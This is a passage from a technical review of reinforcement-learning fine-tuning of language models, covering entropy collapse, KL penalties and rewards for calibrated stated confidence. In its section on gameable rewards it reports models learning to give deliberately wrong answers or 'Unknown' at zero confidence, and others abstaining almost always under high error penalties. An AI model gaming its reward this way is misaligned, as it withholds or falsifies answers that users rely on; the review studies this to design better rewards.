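Jin and colleagues provide the broadest comparison on a single model. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on about 17,000 maths problems, with 16 responses per problem and no KL penalty. The runs below used four updates per batch. Accuracy is the average over five maths benchmarks, and the last column gives the share of questions solved at least once in 64 attempts.

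| Training method | Final entropy | Accuracy | Solved in 64 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO, both limits 0.2 | 0.018 | 45.0% | 71.3% |
| Upper limit 0.28 | 0.539 | 44.0% | 73.8% |
| Lower limit 0.28 | 0.016 | 43.9% | 67.8% |
| Lower limit 0.12 | 0.047 | 42.2% | 69.4% |
| No clipping | 0.067 | 45.0% | 72.0% |
| Clip-Cov | 0.209 | 45.0% | 75.8% |
| KL-Cov | 0.197 | 43.5% | 74.4% |
| Adaptive bonus, target 0.3657 | 0.309 | 45.4% | 73.8% |
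| Only tokens with advantages ≥ 0 | 0.015 | 42.3% | 67.7% |
| Only tokens with advantages ≤ 0 | 0.884 | 42.7% | 73.5% |
| Positive advantages reweighted | 0.187 | 45.7% | 73.2% |

Final entropy differs by a factor of 60 between the highest and lowest runs, but accuracy varies by no more than 3.5 points. Entropy makes more difference in the last column, where every run that ended with entropy above 0.1 did better than every run that ended below it. Keeping entropy high seems to preserve rare successes.

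Loosening the lower limit to 0.28 worsened the collapse, and tightening the limit to 0.12 lessened it, as Park and colleagues' account of clipping predicts. The run without clipping remained stable, whereas the distilled Llama model's gradients exploded in Chen, Li and colleagues' experiment.

The diversity of the training data also affected entropy. In runs with one update per batch, final entropy was 0.118 with the full dataset and between 0.02 and 0.03 with subsets of 616 problems. For four of the five subset sizes, training on problems from a few clusters of similar questions left less entropy than training on the same number picked at random. One of the two smallest subsets still gave 45.1% accuracy, against 44.1% for the full dataset, so narrow data can reduce entropy without reducing accuracy.

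Jin and colleagues conclude that tokens with positive advantages mainly drive collapse, which agrees with Hao and colleagues' experiment on right and wrong responses. To counter this, Jin and colleagues multiply the loss on those tokens by a weight between 0 and 1, which falls by 0.05 when entropy is below 0.2 and rises by 0.05 otherwise. The runs show that the weight controls entropy, but why it does so is less clear. The calculation for quantile baselines implies that training on right responses alone and training on wrong responses alone push the policy in the same expected direction on any one question. The contrast between 0.015 and 0.884 must then come from finite samples, reused batches, clipping, or the different weight each method gives to easy and hard questions.

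### The one direct test

Only Jin and colleagues appear to have varied an entropy bonus and then looked at confidence. They compared four GRPO runs on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, with entropy coefficients of −0.001, 0, 0.001 and 0.002. The negative coefficient rewards low entropy. For each model, they measured the average log-probability per token separately for correct and incorrect responses.

Before training, correct responses generally had higher probabilities than incorrect ones. Ordinary GRPO raised both probabilities and narrowed the gap between them. The negative coefficient made both changes larger. The positive coefficients made them smaller, and 0.002 had a stronger effect than 0.001. GRPO also raised both probabilities and narrowed the gap in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Training that model only on tokens with non-positive advantages left a wider gap than GRPO did, and training it only on tokens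 with non-negative advantages left a narrower one.

The ordering is neat, but half of it is close to a matter of definition. Jin and colleagues sampled responses directly from the model's probabilities, and the average log-probability of tokens sampled that way is

Σ p log p = −H,

which is the entropy with its sign reversed. A bonus that raises entropy has to lower the average log-probability, whether or not the model was overconfident to begin with.

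The gap between right and wrong responses is more informative, but it doesn't measure calibration, and it can shrink without any loss of discrimination. Suppose right responses have a typical token probability of 0.80 and wrong ones 0.70, a gap of 0.134 in log-probability. If training divides every log-probability by five, the typical values become 0.956 and 0.931, and the gap shrinks to 0.027. The responses stay in the same order, so AUROC doesn't change. The paper plots the distributions but reports neither ECE nor AUROC. Its accuracy tables also leave out the runs with a fixed bonus, so readers can't compare those runs' confidence with their accuracy.

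Evidence from Yu and colleagues suggests that the ranking partly survives. Average token entropy is a weighted sum,

H = (share right) × (entropy in right responses) + (share wrong) × (entropy in wrong responses).

If half the responses are right, an average entropy of 0.2 could mean 0.2 in both right and wrong responses, or 0.1 in right ones and 0.3 in wrong ones. Entropy would help spot errors only in the second case. Yu and colleagues found higher entropy in wrong responses for all 12 models they show. When they compared right and wrong responses to the same questions, the difference was statistically clear in 10 of the 12. An entropy bonus rewards total entropy, regardless of whether it is in right or wrong responses.

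In the Llama runs, training on non-positive advantages alone ended with an entropy of 2.18, far above GRPO's, yet the model gave its responses higher probabilities than it had before training. The researchers evaluated the checkpoint with the best validation score, so the two figures may come from different points in a run whose entropy fluctuated widely. If they come from the same point, high entropy in training didn't keep even token confidence from rising.

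Entropy collapse and overconfidence could also be linked because they share a cause. Zhou and colleagues, for example, trace both problems to clipping and to giving every token in a response the same advantage. Raising entropy without addressing the shared cause might then leave the model overconfident. *CARE-RFT* (2026) found a lower ECE in runs that kept more entropy, but those runs also penalized distance from the reference model, which could have preserved calibration by itself.

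### Entropy where the confidence is stated

No published experiment appears to have measured stated confidence with and without an entropy remedy. The nearest evidence comes from Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*. They trained Qwen3-8B with Damani and colleagues' reward, which scores the stated confidence as well as the answer. They measured entropy only at the tokens that state the confidence.

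The entropy of the stated confidence values stayed low throughout training, and the model tried few different values on any one question. ECE fell, but AUROC did not rise. Even before reinforcement learning, fewer than 5% of responses from each of three models examined stated a confidence below 50%. The paper's analysis shows that the push training gives a confidence value's logit is at most proportional to that value's probability. If a model states "40%" once in a thousand responses, the logit for 40% can receive only about a thousandth of the largest possible push, even when 40% is the right number.

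Entropy at these few tokens might therefore matter more than entropy in general, but only if the reward depends on the confidence the model states. With an ordinary outcome reward, a number written after the answer doesn't affect the score, so an entropy bonus there would push the model towards stating confidence at random. With a reward that scores confidence, a bonus could help early in training by getting the model to try more values, but any randomness left at the end would worsen the score. On questions that a model gets right 60% of the time, always stating 60% gives a Brier score of 0.24, while switching at random between 40% and 80% gives a worse score of 0.28.

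## Whether a KL penalty preserves the original model's uncertainty

An entropy bonus rewards any kind of randomness, whereas a KL penalty pulls the policy towards the reference model's distribution. If the reference model hedges after a third of its answers, a policy that stops hedging incurs a penalty. The KL penalty therefore seems a better way to preserve expressed uncertainty. The penalized objective also has an exact solution, so we can work out what the penalty would preserve.

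### The optimal policy

With a penalty coefficient β, training maximizes

J(π) = average reward − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref),

where π is the policy and π_ref the reference model. The best possible policy gives each response y a probability of

π*(y) = π_ref(y) × exp(R(y)/β) / Z,

where R(y) is the response's reward and Z is the constant that makes the probabilities sum to 1. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives a short proof, which rewrites the objective in terms of π*:

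J(π) = β log Z − β × KL(π ‖ π*).

The first term doesn't depend on the policy, and the second is zero only when π equals π*.

*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) interprets this formula as Bayesian updating, with the reference model as the prior and exp(R/β) as the weight of the evidence. With a right-or-wrong reward, the evidence is that the response is right, and a smaller β gives this evidence more weight. As β approaches zero, π* approaches the reference model's distribution restricted to correct responses.

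If the reference model succeeds on a question with probability p, the penalized optimum succeeds with probability

p* = p e^(1/β) / (p e^(1/β) + 1 − p).

Training multiplies the odds of success by e^(1/β). For p = 0.3, the success rate becomes 0.54 at β = 1, 0.76 at β = 0.5 and 0.9999 at β = 0.1. DeepSeek's coefficient of 0.001 would multiply the odds by e¹⁰⁰⁰. With a penalty that weak, the optimal policy is practically certain to succeed on any question that the reference model had a realistic chance of getting right.

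GRPO's division by the standard deviation weakens the penalty further. The standard deviation of a right-or-wrong reward is at most 0.5, so dividing by it is equivalent to at least halving β. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Mroueh, 2025) analyses an idealized version in which each round of training fully optimizes the penalized objective and calculates advantages from the previous round's success rate. With β = 1 and an initial success rate of 0.3, its formula gives 0.79 after one round and more than 0.999 after nine. Without the division, the success rate would rise to 0.54 in the first round and stay there.

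Real training runs stop well short of this optimum. When Mroueh trained a small Qwen model on school-level word problems with β = 0.1, the model's success rate on test questions rose from 21% to 37.5% in one pass through the data. The formula therefore describes the optimum that training moves toward, and a finished model may be far from it.

### What happens to stated confidence

With a KL penalty, the optimal policy keeps the reference model's relative odds between any two responses with the same reward. If the reference model writes "10" twice as often as "10, though I'm not certain", so does the optimal policy, whatever the value of β. All mixtures of correct responses have the same expected reward, so even a tiny penalty makes the reference model's proportions optimal.

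A confidence rating written after the answer can't change the reward. The formula therefore implies that, after any given solution, the optimal policy gives each rating exactly the same probability as the reference model does. The reward's average direct effect on the rating's words is zero, so the penalty is the only direct and consistent influence on them and could counteract random drift. But the penalty acts only on text that the model writes during training. In the runs by Damani and colleagues, the model stated its confidence only when tested, so a penalty would have had no ratings to act on.

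The overall mix of ratings still changes, because the policy writes different solutions. Suppose the reference model is perfectly calibrated on a question and gets it right 30% of the time. It states 60% confidence in 40% of its responses and 10% confidence in the rest. The table shows how the optimal policy differs from this model.

| | Accuracy | Average stated confidence | Accuracy when it states 60% | Accuracy when it states 10% |
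|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 30% | 30% | 60% | 10% |
| β = 1 | 54% | 37% | 80% | 23% |
| β = 0.5 | 76% | 43% | 92% | 45% |
| β = 0.1 | 99.99% | 50% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

Average confidence rises towards 50%, the reference model's average confidence when it is right. Accuracy rises much faster, so the trained model is underconfident on this question.

The same holds for any set of training questions. The optimal policy never makes a right response less likely or a wrong one more likely, whatever confidence the response states. Accuracy at each confidence level therefore can't fall, and it rises wherever the reference model was sometimes right and sometimes wrong. A calibrated reference model would become underconfident on its training questions.

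The model could then be overconfident on new questions, if the change in tone carries over to them and the gain in accuracy doesn't. With β = 0.5, the model in the example would state 43% confidence on average while still getting 30% right.

This last step is an inference from the formula, and nobody seems to have tested it directly. It resembles Ma and colleagues' argument that near-certainty spreads to similar questions while correctness does not. Some evidence is consistent with the inference, though it comes from training without a KL penalty. In Damani and colleagues' HotpotQA run, confidence rose on both the trained task and unfamiliar ones, but accuracy rose substantially only on the trained task. Jin and colleagues measured how uncertain a model was when predicting the text of the prompts themselves. After training on mathematics, this uncertainty fell most on mathematical prompts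 but also fell on others.

This explanation probably doesn't account for most of the rise of about 7 points in the HotpotQA run. The base model's AUROC was only 0.54, so it sounded almost the same when it was right as when it was wrong. If it used just two confidence levels, 50% and 100%, always sounding the way it did when it was right would add about 2.4 points. Even with levels of 0% and 100%, the increase would be less than 5 points.

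### Reverse and forward KL

KL divergence isn't symmetric. The version used so far, called reverse KL, averages log(π/π_ref) over the policy's responses. Forward KL averages log(π_ref/π) over the reference model's responses. Suppose the reference model hedges half the time and the policy hedges 1% of the time. Reverse KL is then 0.64 and forward KL is 1.61. If the policy stops hedging, reverse KL rises only to 0.69, while forward KL becomes infinite.

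Researchers often describe reverse KL as "mode-seeking", because it lets a policy settle on one kind of response, and forward KL as "mass-covering". *The Choice of Divergence* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) goes further and names reverse KL as a primary cause of lost diversity. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) concludes instead that the penalty prevents collapse, because the formula for π* leaves some probability on every response that the reference model can produce. However, that probability can be negligible. In the example with β = 0.1, all wrong responses together keep about 0.01%.

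GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, argue that the usual intuition comes from fitting simple distributions. A single bell curve can't match a target with two peaks, so reverse KL makes it cover one peak and forward KL makes it stretch over both. A language model is flexible enough to match both peaks, and then the strength of the penalty, the rewards and the reference model matter more than the direction of the KL. For forward KL, they derive an optimum of

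π(y) = β π_ref(y) / (Λ − R(y)),

where Λ is the number above the highest reward that makes the probabilities sum to 1. The next table compares the two optima for a reference success rate of 0.3.

| β | Success rate with reverse KL | With forward KL |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.54 | 0.55 |
| 0.5 | 0.76 | 0.71 |
| 0.1 | 0.9999 | 0.93 |
| 0.001 | practically 1 | 0.9993 |

When β is small, forward KL leaves more probability on wrong responses than reverse KL does. But both preserve the reference model's relative probabilities of correct responses, so they affect stated confidence similarly.

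It isn't always clear whether a training run used forward or reverse KL. GRPO's objective includes a term meant to estimate reverse KL, but Vojnovic and Yun (2025), in *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?*, show that differentiating this term in the standard way gives essentially the update for forward KL. (They use the names "reverse" and "forward" the other way round.) Experiments with GRPO's usual penalty may therefore have used something closer to forward KL, even when the penalty is described as reverse KL.

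### Does the penalty prevent collapse in practice?

GX-Chen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B to output either 1 or 2 at random, with a reward of 1 for either number in the right format. They varied the weight on the KL penalty, β, using values that included 0.001 and 0.03. All but one of the ordinary runs collapsed to a single number. Most collapsed to 1, which was also the original model's more likely output.

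They present this as support for their analysis of the optimum, but it fits only partly. The optimal policy keeps the original ratio of 1s to 2s, so the analysis doesn't predict that a policy will drop one of them, let alone that some runs will settle on the less likely number. The path of training probably caused the collapse, as in the toy policy of Lochab and colleagues, where an early lead grew through repeated reinforcement. A weak KL penalty does little to stop this. If the reference model produced both numbers equally often, the penalty for always answering 1 would be β × 0.69, or about 0.02 at β = 0.03, compared with 1 for an invalid answer. Sinha and colleagues likewise argue that a KL penalty only opposes the pressure towards collapse and needs careful tuning.

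As a remedy, GX-Chen and colleagues give rarer correct responses a higher reward, so that the optimal policy makes all correct responses equally likely. Many of their runs then produced 1s and 2s in nearly equal numbers. This remedy could harm stated confidence, because it would change the proportions of hedged and unhedged answers that the penalty was supposed to preserve.

Li and colleagues compared the two directions of KL more directly. They trained Llama-3.1-8B to write database queries using the Bird dataset, then tested it on Bird, a second query dataset called Spider, and six mathematics benchmarks. In the results for 16 attempts, a question counts as solved if any attempt succeeds. The mathematics column averages scores of this kind for 8 to 64 attempts.

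| Training | Bird, one attempt | Bird, 16 attempts | Spider, 16 attempts | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.4% | 75.0% | 93.2% | 60.4% |
| GRPO without a penalty | 58.5% | 67.7% | 80.6% | 52.4% |
| Reverse KL | 60.0% | 71.8% | 80.6% | 48.5% |
| Forward KL | 60.4% | 71.6% | 85.7% | 61.0% |

On Bird, training with a reverse KL penalty preserved more of the original model's range than training without a penalty, so the penalty can't have caused the loss there. On mathematics, which the model hadn't trained on, reverse KL preserved less of that range than no penalty did, while forward KL preserved all of it. This difference matters for uncertainty because overconfidence tends to grow on unfamiliar tasks.

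Li and colleagues' forward-KL version also differs in where it applies the penalty. It applies none on hard questions. On questions that the original model got right in at least six of eight attempts, it trains the model to keep producing its own correct responses. If those responses stated a confidence, this training would reinforce the tone the model uses when it is right about easy questions, which could raise its stated confidence on other questions. The paper measures accuracy and diversity, but not calibration.

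### Why many developers leave the penalty out

In Cui and colleagues' mathematics runs, a KL penalty towards the reference model kept policy entropy stable but lowered accuracy. They set the coefficient to zero by default and note that most recent recipes do the same. Their own method, KL-Cov, penalizes only selected tokens. Li and colleagues found that with a reverse-KL coefficient above 0.02, their model learned no better than with DAPO, which has no penalty. *iGRPO* (2026) reports that small coefficients such as 0.0001 made little difference to accuracy, and uses zero to save computation.

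A KL coefficient (β) small enough not to interfere with accuracy may also be too small to preserve expressed uncertainty. Suppose the reference model follows half its answers with "60%" and half with "100%", and the policy learns to write "100%" every time. At β = 0.001, the penalty for this change is 0.0007 in reward. Zhou and colleagues make a similar point about single tokens. When a token has become more likely than it was in the reference model, the penalty pulls its probability back with a strength of at most β, while advantages are often around 1. The pull is stronger on tokens that have become less likely. For a hedge whose probability has fallen from 10% to 1%, it is nine times β, but the policy now writes that hedge in only one response in a hundred, so the pull rarely applies.

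Some KL penalties do even less to preserve the original model's uncertainty. *Ignore the KL Penalty!* (2025) weights the penalty at each token by how certain the original model was there. This keeps the policy close to the original where the original was sure and constrains it least where the original was unsure, so that it can explore there. The method worked better than a standard penalty on addition problems with long numbers, but the paper acknowledges that it doesn't address overconfidence.

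Replacing the reference model during training, as DeepSeek did, also weakens the penalty's connection to the original model. If training reached the optimum each time, every replacement would multiply the odds of success by another factor of e^(1/β), and the model's tone would shift again, starting from the new reference.

### What the experiments measured

No published experiment appears to have varied β in outcome training and reported ECE or AUROC. The closest is *Where to Look* (2026), which tests whether models can move through a scene to a target viewpoint and stop there. Before reinforcement learning, the model's rate of false stops was 2.4%. After GRPO, it was 10.9% with β = 0.05 and 23.5% with β = 0.01. Stopping in the wrong place resembles a confident wrong answer, so the stronger penalty seems to have preserved some caution. But the success rate also fell, from 24.8% to 15.0% with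 the stronger penalty and 9.4% with the weaker one, so the stronger penalty may only have limited the damage from training that went badly.

The lower ECE in *CARE-RFT* also fits the view that a penalty helps, although those runs kept more entropy too. In *ReCo* (2026), two ways of training Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B ended at similar KL distances from the reference model, but one had a final entropy of 0.164 and the other 0.041. A developer who monitors only the KL distance could therefore miss a large loss of entropy.

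*Large Language Models Must Be Taught to Know What They Don't Know* (2024) used supervised training to teach models to give calibrated confidence, and compared divergences for keeping them close to their original behaviour. Neither direction of KL gave the best results, so the paper used the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric measure that compares each model with the average of the two.

### Whether the original uncertainty is worth preserving

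Even a KL penalty that perfectly preserved the reference model's expressed confidence would also preserve any overconfidence. The reference model is usually an instruction-tuned model, according to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, and such a model may already be overconfident. *Test-time Calibration Learning for Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) found that, before any further training, Qwen3-8B stated more confidence than its accuracy justified on both competition mathematics and factual questions.

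Older results suggest that useful uncertainty can survive reinforcement learning even when the probabilities look wrong. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022) found that a model trained on human preferences appeared badly calibrated, but that dividing its logits by a single temperature of 2.5 largely fixed this on several tests. For a choice between two options, this lowers a probability of 95% to 76%. The paper warns that more intensive training might cause damage that a temperature can't repair.

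## Whether rewarding calibrated confidence solves the problem

A KL penalty can at best preserve the uncertainty that the original model expressed. Damani and colleagues change the reward instead, so that the confidence a model states affects its score. In their method, RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards), the model gives an answer and a confidence q between 0 and 1. The reward is correctness minus the Brier score:

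reward = c − (q − c)², where c is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one.

| Stated confidence | Reward if right | Reward if wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 | −1 |
| 60% | 0.84 | −0.36 |
| 0% | 0 | 0 |

### The best confidence and the best answer

Suppose an answer is right with probability p. Its expected correctness is p, and its expected Brier score is (q − p)² + p(1 − p). Subtracting one from the other gives an expected reward of

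p − p(1 − p) − (q − p)² = p² − (q − p)².

Damani and colleagues prove two claims about this reward, both of which follow from the formula. First, the best confidence for any given answer is q = p, since q appears only in the last term. Second, the best answer to give is the one most likely to be right, because the expected reward at that confidence is p², which grows with p. An answer with an 80% chance of being right earns 0.64 on average, and one with a 40% chance earns 0.16, so a model can't gain by giving a worse answer whose confidence is easier to judge.

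Squaring the success rate also weakens the incentive to improve on hard questions. Raising the success rate from 80% to 90% adds 0.17 to the expected reward, but raising it from 5% to 15% adds only 0.02. A correctness-only reward would add 0.10 in both cases.

RLCR doesn't encourage abstaining either. If "I don't know" counts as a wrong answer, it earns at most 0, while a guess with a small chance p of being correct earns p² on average if the stated confidence is p. The best policy is therefore to guess and state a low confidence.

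### Why a logarithmic score fails

Any strictly proper scoring rule makes q = p the best confidence, but not every one makes the likeliest answer the best answer. If the logarithmic score replaces the Brier score, a right answer earns 1 + ln q and a wrong one earns ln(1 − q). With q = p, the expected reward is

p + p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p).

An answer with an even chance of being right then scores 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average. The model can score higher by deliberately giving a wrong answer with 0% confidence, which scores 0.

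With the log score, a larger reward for correctness reduces the problem but doesn't eliminate it. Suppose a right answer earns a bonus of λ instead of 1, and the model's confidence matches its probability p of being right. When p is below 1/(1 + e^λ), raising it still lowers the expected reward. That threshold is 27% for λ = 1 and 0.7% for λ = 5, and it never reaches zero. The Brier score avoids this because it is bounded. At any given confidence, it penalizes a right answer by at most 1 more than a wrong one, so a bonus of 1 is always enough to offset the difference.

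### Which rewards a model can game

Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, work out the general condition. Let a right answer with confidence q earn f(q) and a wrong one earn g(q). The expected reward is p f(q) + (1 − p) g(q), and for it to peak at q = p, its slope there must be zero. This requires

f′(q)/(1 − q) = −g′(q)/q for every q,

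and the shared value must never be negative, so that confidence pays when the answer is right and costs when it is wrong.

The remaining requirement is that greater accuracy must not lower the expected reward. When confidence is calibrated, the expected reward changes with p at a rate of f(p) − g(p), so a right answer must earn at least as much as a wrong one given with the same confidence. Since f never falls as confidence rises and g never increases, the difference is smallest at the lowest confidence, and it is enough to check that f is at least as large as g there.

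Under RLCR, a wrong answer never earns more than a right one given with the same confidence, though both earn 0 at 0% confidence. If the Brier score counts double, this no longer holds, because a right answer at 0% confidence earns −1 and a wrong one earns 0. The table gives the highest expected reward an answer can earn under each of three reward functions.

| Chance of being right | RLCR | Brier score counted double | Correctness plus log score |
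|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 25% | 0.06 | −0.13 | −0.31 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0 | −0.19 |
| 80% | 0.64 | 0.48 | 0.30 |
| 100% | 1 | 1 | 1 |

With the doubled Brier score, an answer that is certain to be wrong earns more reward on average than any attempt with less than a 50% chance of being correct. With the log score, the threshold is about 65%.

Tan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B on these and other rewards. The next table shows its accuracy on a version of HotpotQA with two source paragraphs removed at random, so some questions lack the evidence needed to answer them.

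| Reward | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| RLCR | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
| Brier score counted double | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
| Correctness plus log score | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% |
| Correctness plus weakened log score | 62.7% | 42.0% | 20.9% |
| Brier score alone | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Doubling the Brier score eliminated about a sixth of the right answers to easy questions and more than half of those to hard ones, a pattern the theory predicts. Some of the models trained on gameable rewards ended up responding "Unknown" with a confidence of 0. The weakened log score, which divides the logarithm by ln 202, satisfies the condition for any confidence above about 0.5%, and the model didn't exploit the gap below that. A developer who prefers the log score can therefore weaken it and clip very low confidences.

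A model doesn't always learn to exploit a loophole in its reward. On one set of harder maths problems, DeepMath, the doubled Brier score and the log score both reduced accuracy to almost zero. On another, BigMath, doubling the Brier score had almost no effect, even on hard problems that the model got right only 32% of the time. Tan and colleagues don't establish why the results differed.

### Rewards that lean towards over- or underconfidence

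All the rewards that strictly satisfy the condition have the same best confidence, q = p, but they penalize other values of q differently. Suppose the true chance of a right answer is 70%. Under RLCR, stating either 90% or 50% lowers the expected reward by 0.04. Under a reward that Tan and colleagues call Overconfidence-4, stating 90% lowers it by 0.018 and stating 50% lowers it by 0.024. Their Brier-log hybrid gives q for a right answer and q + ln(1 − q) for a wrong one, so stating 90% lowers the expected reward by 0.130 and stating 50% lowers it by 0.047.

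These differences would vanish if training reached the optimum, but training usually ends before then. In the experiments, models trained on correctness alone were the most overconfident, and overconfidence generally declined as the reward penalized it more heavily. The exception was Qwen3-4B on DeepMath, where many responses broke the required format.

With the hybrid reward, Qwen2.5-3B reached only 33.1% accuracy on DeepMath's easy problems, against 53.1% with correctness alone. The hybrid still looks attractive for uses where overconfidence does the most damage, and a model can't gain by gaming it. But the condition guarantees only that right answers are optimal, and training may not find them. One possible reason is that when the model's chance p of answering correctly is small, its expected reward is only about p²/2, half of what RLCR gives, so hard questions provide even less incentive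 to improve.

### What RLCR achieved

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with RLCR on the same HotpotQA and math questions as their correctness-only models. They dropped GRPO's division by the standard deviation. The table also includes an alternative that takes more compute, in which a second 7-billion-parameter model is trained to predict whether the correctness-only model's answers are right.

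| Training | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC | Accuracy, unfamiliar tasks | ECE, unfamiliar tasks | AUROC, unfamiliar tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA: correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| HotpotQA: with classifier | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.66 | 53.9% | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| HotpotQA: RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |
| Maths: correctness only | 72.9% | 0.26 | 0.47 | 52.5% | 0.49 | 0.52 |
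| Maths: with classifier | 72.9% | 0.10 | 0.78 | 52.5% | 0.33 | 0.55 |
| Maths: RLCR | 72.7% | 0.10 | 0.67 | 50.9% | 0.25 | 0.60 |
| Maths: RLCR after warm-up | 72.2% | 0.08 | 0.78 | 43.8% | 0.18 | 0.66 |

On HotpotQA itself, RLCR nearly eliminated the calibration error with almost no loss of accuracy. The rise in AUROC from 0.50 to 0.68 on unfamiliar tasks is more impressive, because accuracy there differed by only about two points, which can explain little of the rise. The separate classifier did as well as RLCR or better on the maths it was trained on, but worse on unfamiliar tasks.

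An ECE of 0.21 is still a large error. Damani and colleagues also sampled several answers to each question and added up the model's confidence in each distinct answer. Since only one answer can be right, the total should not exceed 100%. It was close to 100% on HotpotQA. On unfamiliar datasets it exceeded 100%, though by less than the correctness-only model's total did.

RLCR has the model write an analysis of what might be wrong with its answer before it states its confidence. On mathematics these analyses stayed generic, so for the warm-up row the researchers first fine-tuned the model on 500 examples with analyses written by DeepSeek-R1. This gave the best calibration but cut accuracy on unfamiliar tasks to 43.8%, below the base model's 47.8%. They suspect that the fine-tuning made the model forget some of what it knew.

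Most of the improvement comes from the reward rather than the written analysis. When the correctness-only model also had to write an analysis, its ECE on HotpotQA fell only from 0.37 to 0.34. When the RLCR model skipped the analysis, its ECE rose from 0.03 to 0.09, still far below the correctness-only model's, and its responses shrank from 249 tokens to 113.

This reward doesn't always raise AUROC, however, as Wang, Luo and colleagues found with Qwen3-8B.

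### Scoring only the confidence

The log score doesn't reinforce deliberately wrong answers if training updates only the model's stated confidence. In *Rewarding Doubt*, Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues (2025) had a model answer a question, then treated that answer as part of the prompt. The model then wrote a confidence from 0 to 10, and PPO updated it only on those tokens, with a clipped log score as the reward.

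Rewarding calibrated confidence while training Llama-3-8B on TriviaQA reduced expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.346 to 0.023 and raised AUROC from 0.586 to 0.859, while accuracy stayed at 63.1%. A probe trained on the model's activations had a slightly lower ECE (0.019) but a lower AUROC (0.817). Leng and colleagues' two methods for correcting a reward model's bias towards confident wording left ECE above 0.32 in the same comparison.

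The remaining calibration error varied by model. ECE fell from 0.533 to 0.148 for Qwen2.5-3B and from 0.321 to 0.092 for Gemma-2-9B. AUROC rose to at least 0.86 for every model tested, so rescaling the confidence scores afterward could probably remove much of the remaining error.

The Llama model's new skill carried over only partly to other tasks. On medical exam questions, ECE improved from 0.448 to 0.115. On CommonsenseQA, ECE didn't improve (0.282 before and 0.293 after), although AUROC rose from 0.543 to 0.639.

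These results suggest that the models already had much of the information they needed to judge their answers, and that training taught them to report it. But the method can't teach a model to solve problems, so a developer would have to combine it with other training to improve accuracy.

### Penalties for errors and rewards for abstaining

A developer can also reward caution without asking for a number. Kalai and colleagues propose a rule for exams in which a right answer earns 1, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t), where t is a confidence threshold. An answer with probability p of being right then earns on average

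p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t),

which is positive only if p exceeds t. For t = 0.75, the penalty is 3. Answering earns +0.2 on average at a confidence of 80% and −0.2 at 70%.

RLCR's reward is equivalent to an average over such exams. If all the rewards are multiplied by 1 − t, a right answer earns 1 − t and a wrong one loses t. A model with confidence q should answer when the threshold is below q and abstain otherwise. Its average reward over all thresholds from 0 to 1 is then q − q²/2 if its answer is right and −q²/2 if it is wrong. Doubling these gives 1 − (1 − q)² and −q², which are RLCR's rewards. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) derives its reward this way, and Tan and colleagues show that weighting the thresholds differently produces other rewards that a model can't game.

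Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025), in *Honesty over Accuracy*, first tested whether telling a model the penalty for errors is enough to make it abstain. They gave 11 models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, the option to abstain and announced penalties of up to 100 points per error. On 1,273 medical questions, the models never abstained, although 6% to 36% of the answers were wrong. The penalties had somewhat more effect on graduate-level science questions, where GPT-4o's abstention rate rose from 4.9% to 20.8%. These models are all old now, and some current ones decline to answer far more readily.

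They then trained a separate model for each penalty. The results below are for Qwen3.5-4B on hard competition mathematics.

| Penalty | Threshold | Right | Abstained | Wrong | Accuracy when answering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 88.5% | 0.1% | 11.4% | 88.6% |
| 1 | 50% | 87.6% | 6.1% | 6.3% | 93.3% |
| 2 | 67% | 85.8% | 8.2% | 6.1% | 93.4% |
| 5 | 83% | 81.8% | 13.0% | 5.2% | 94.0% |
| 10 | 91% | 62.9% | 34.4% | 2.8% | 95.8% |

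A penalty of 1 is a good trade here, since it removes almost half the errors and less than one point of right answers. Raising the penalty from 5 to 10 removes another 2.5 points of errors but also 19 points of right answers, which is worthwhile only if errors really are that harmful.

High penalties for wrong answers can make a model abstain from everything. On medical questions, a small model trained with a penalty of 10 abstained 99.6% of the time. This was close to the best it could do, because answering scores better than abstaining only when the answer is more than 91% likely to be right, and no version of the model got more than 87% of its answers right. On logic puzzles, a model trained with a penalty of 20 also always abstained, which earned it 0. This was a training failure, because the model trained with a penalty of 10 would have earned 0.56 per puzzle even with wrong answers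 penalized at 20. The likely cause is that models make many errors early in training, so abstaining earns more than answering at that stage. Once a model always abstains, all its responses to a question earn the same reward, so training produces no updates that could get it answering again.

Mohamadi and colleagues also trained an RLCR model on the same mathematics problems and let it answer only when its stated confidence reached the threshold. With a penalty of 1, it did almost as well as the model trained for that penalty, but with a penalty of 10 it scored about 0.17 per question, compared with 0.35 for the model trained for that penalty. Part of the gap arose because its stated confidence was coarse. Thresholds of 67% and 83% gave nearly identical results, so the model must rarely have stated a confidence between them. With a penalty of 10, keeping the threshold at 83% would have raised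 its score to about 0.23.

### One model for many thresholds

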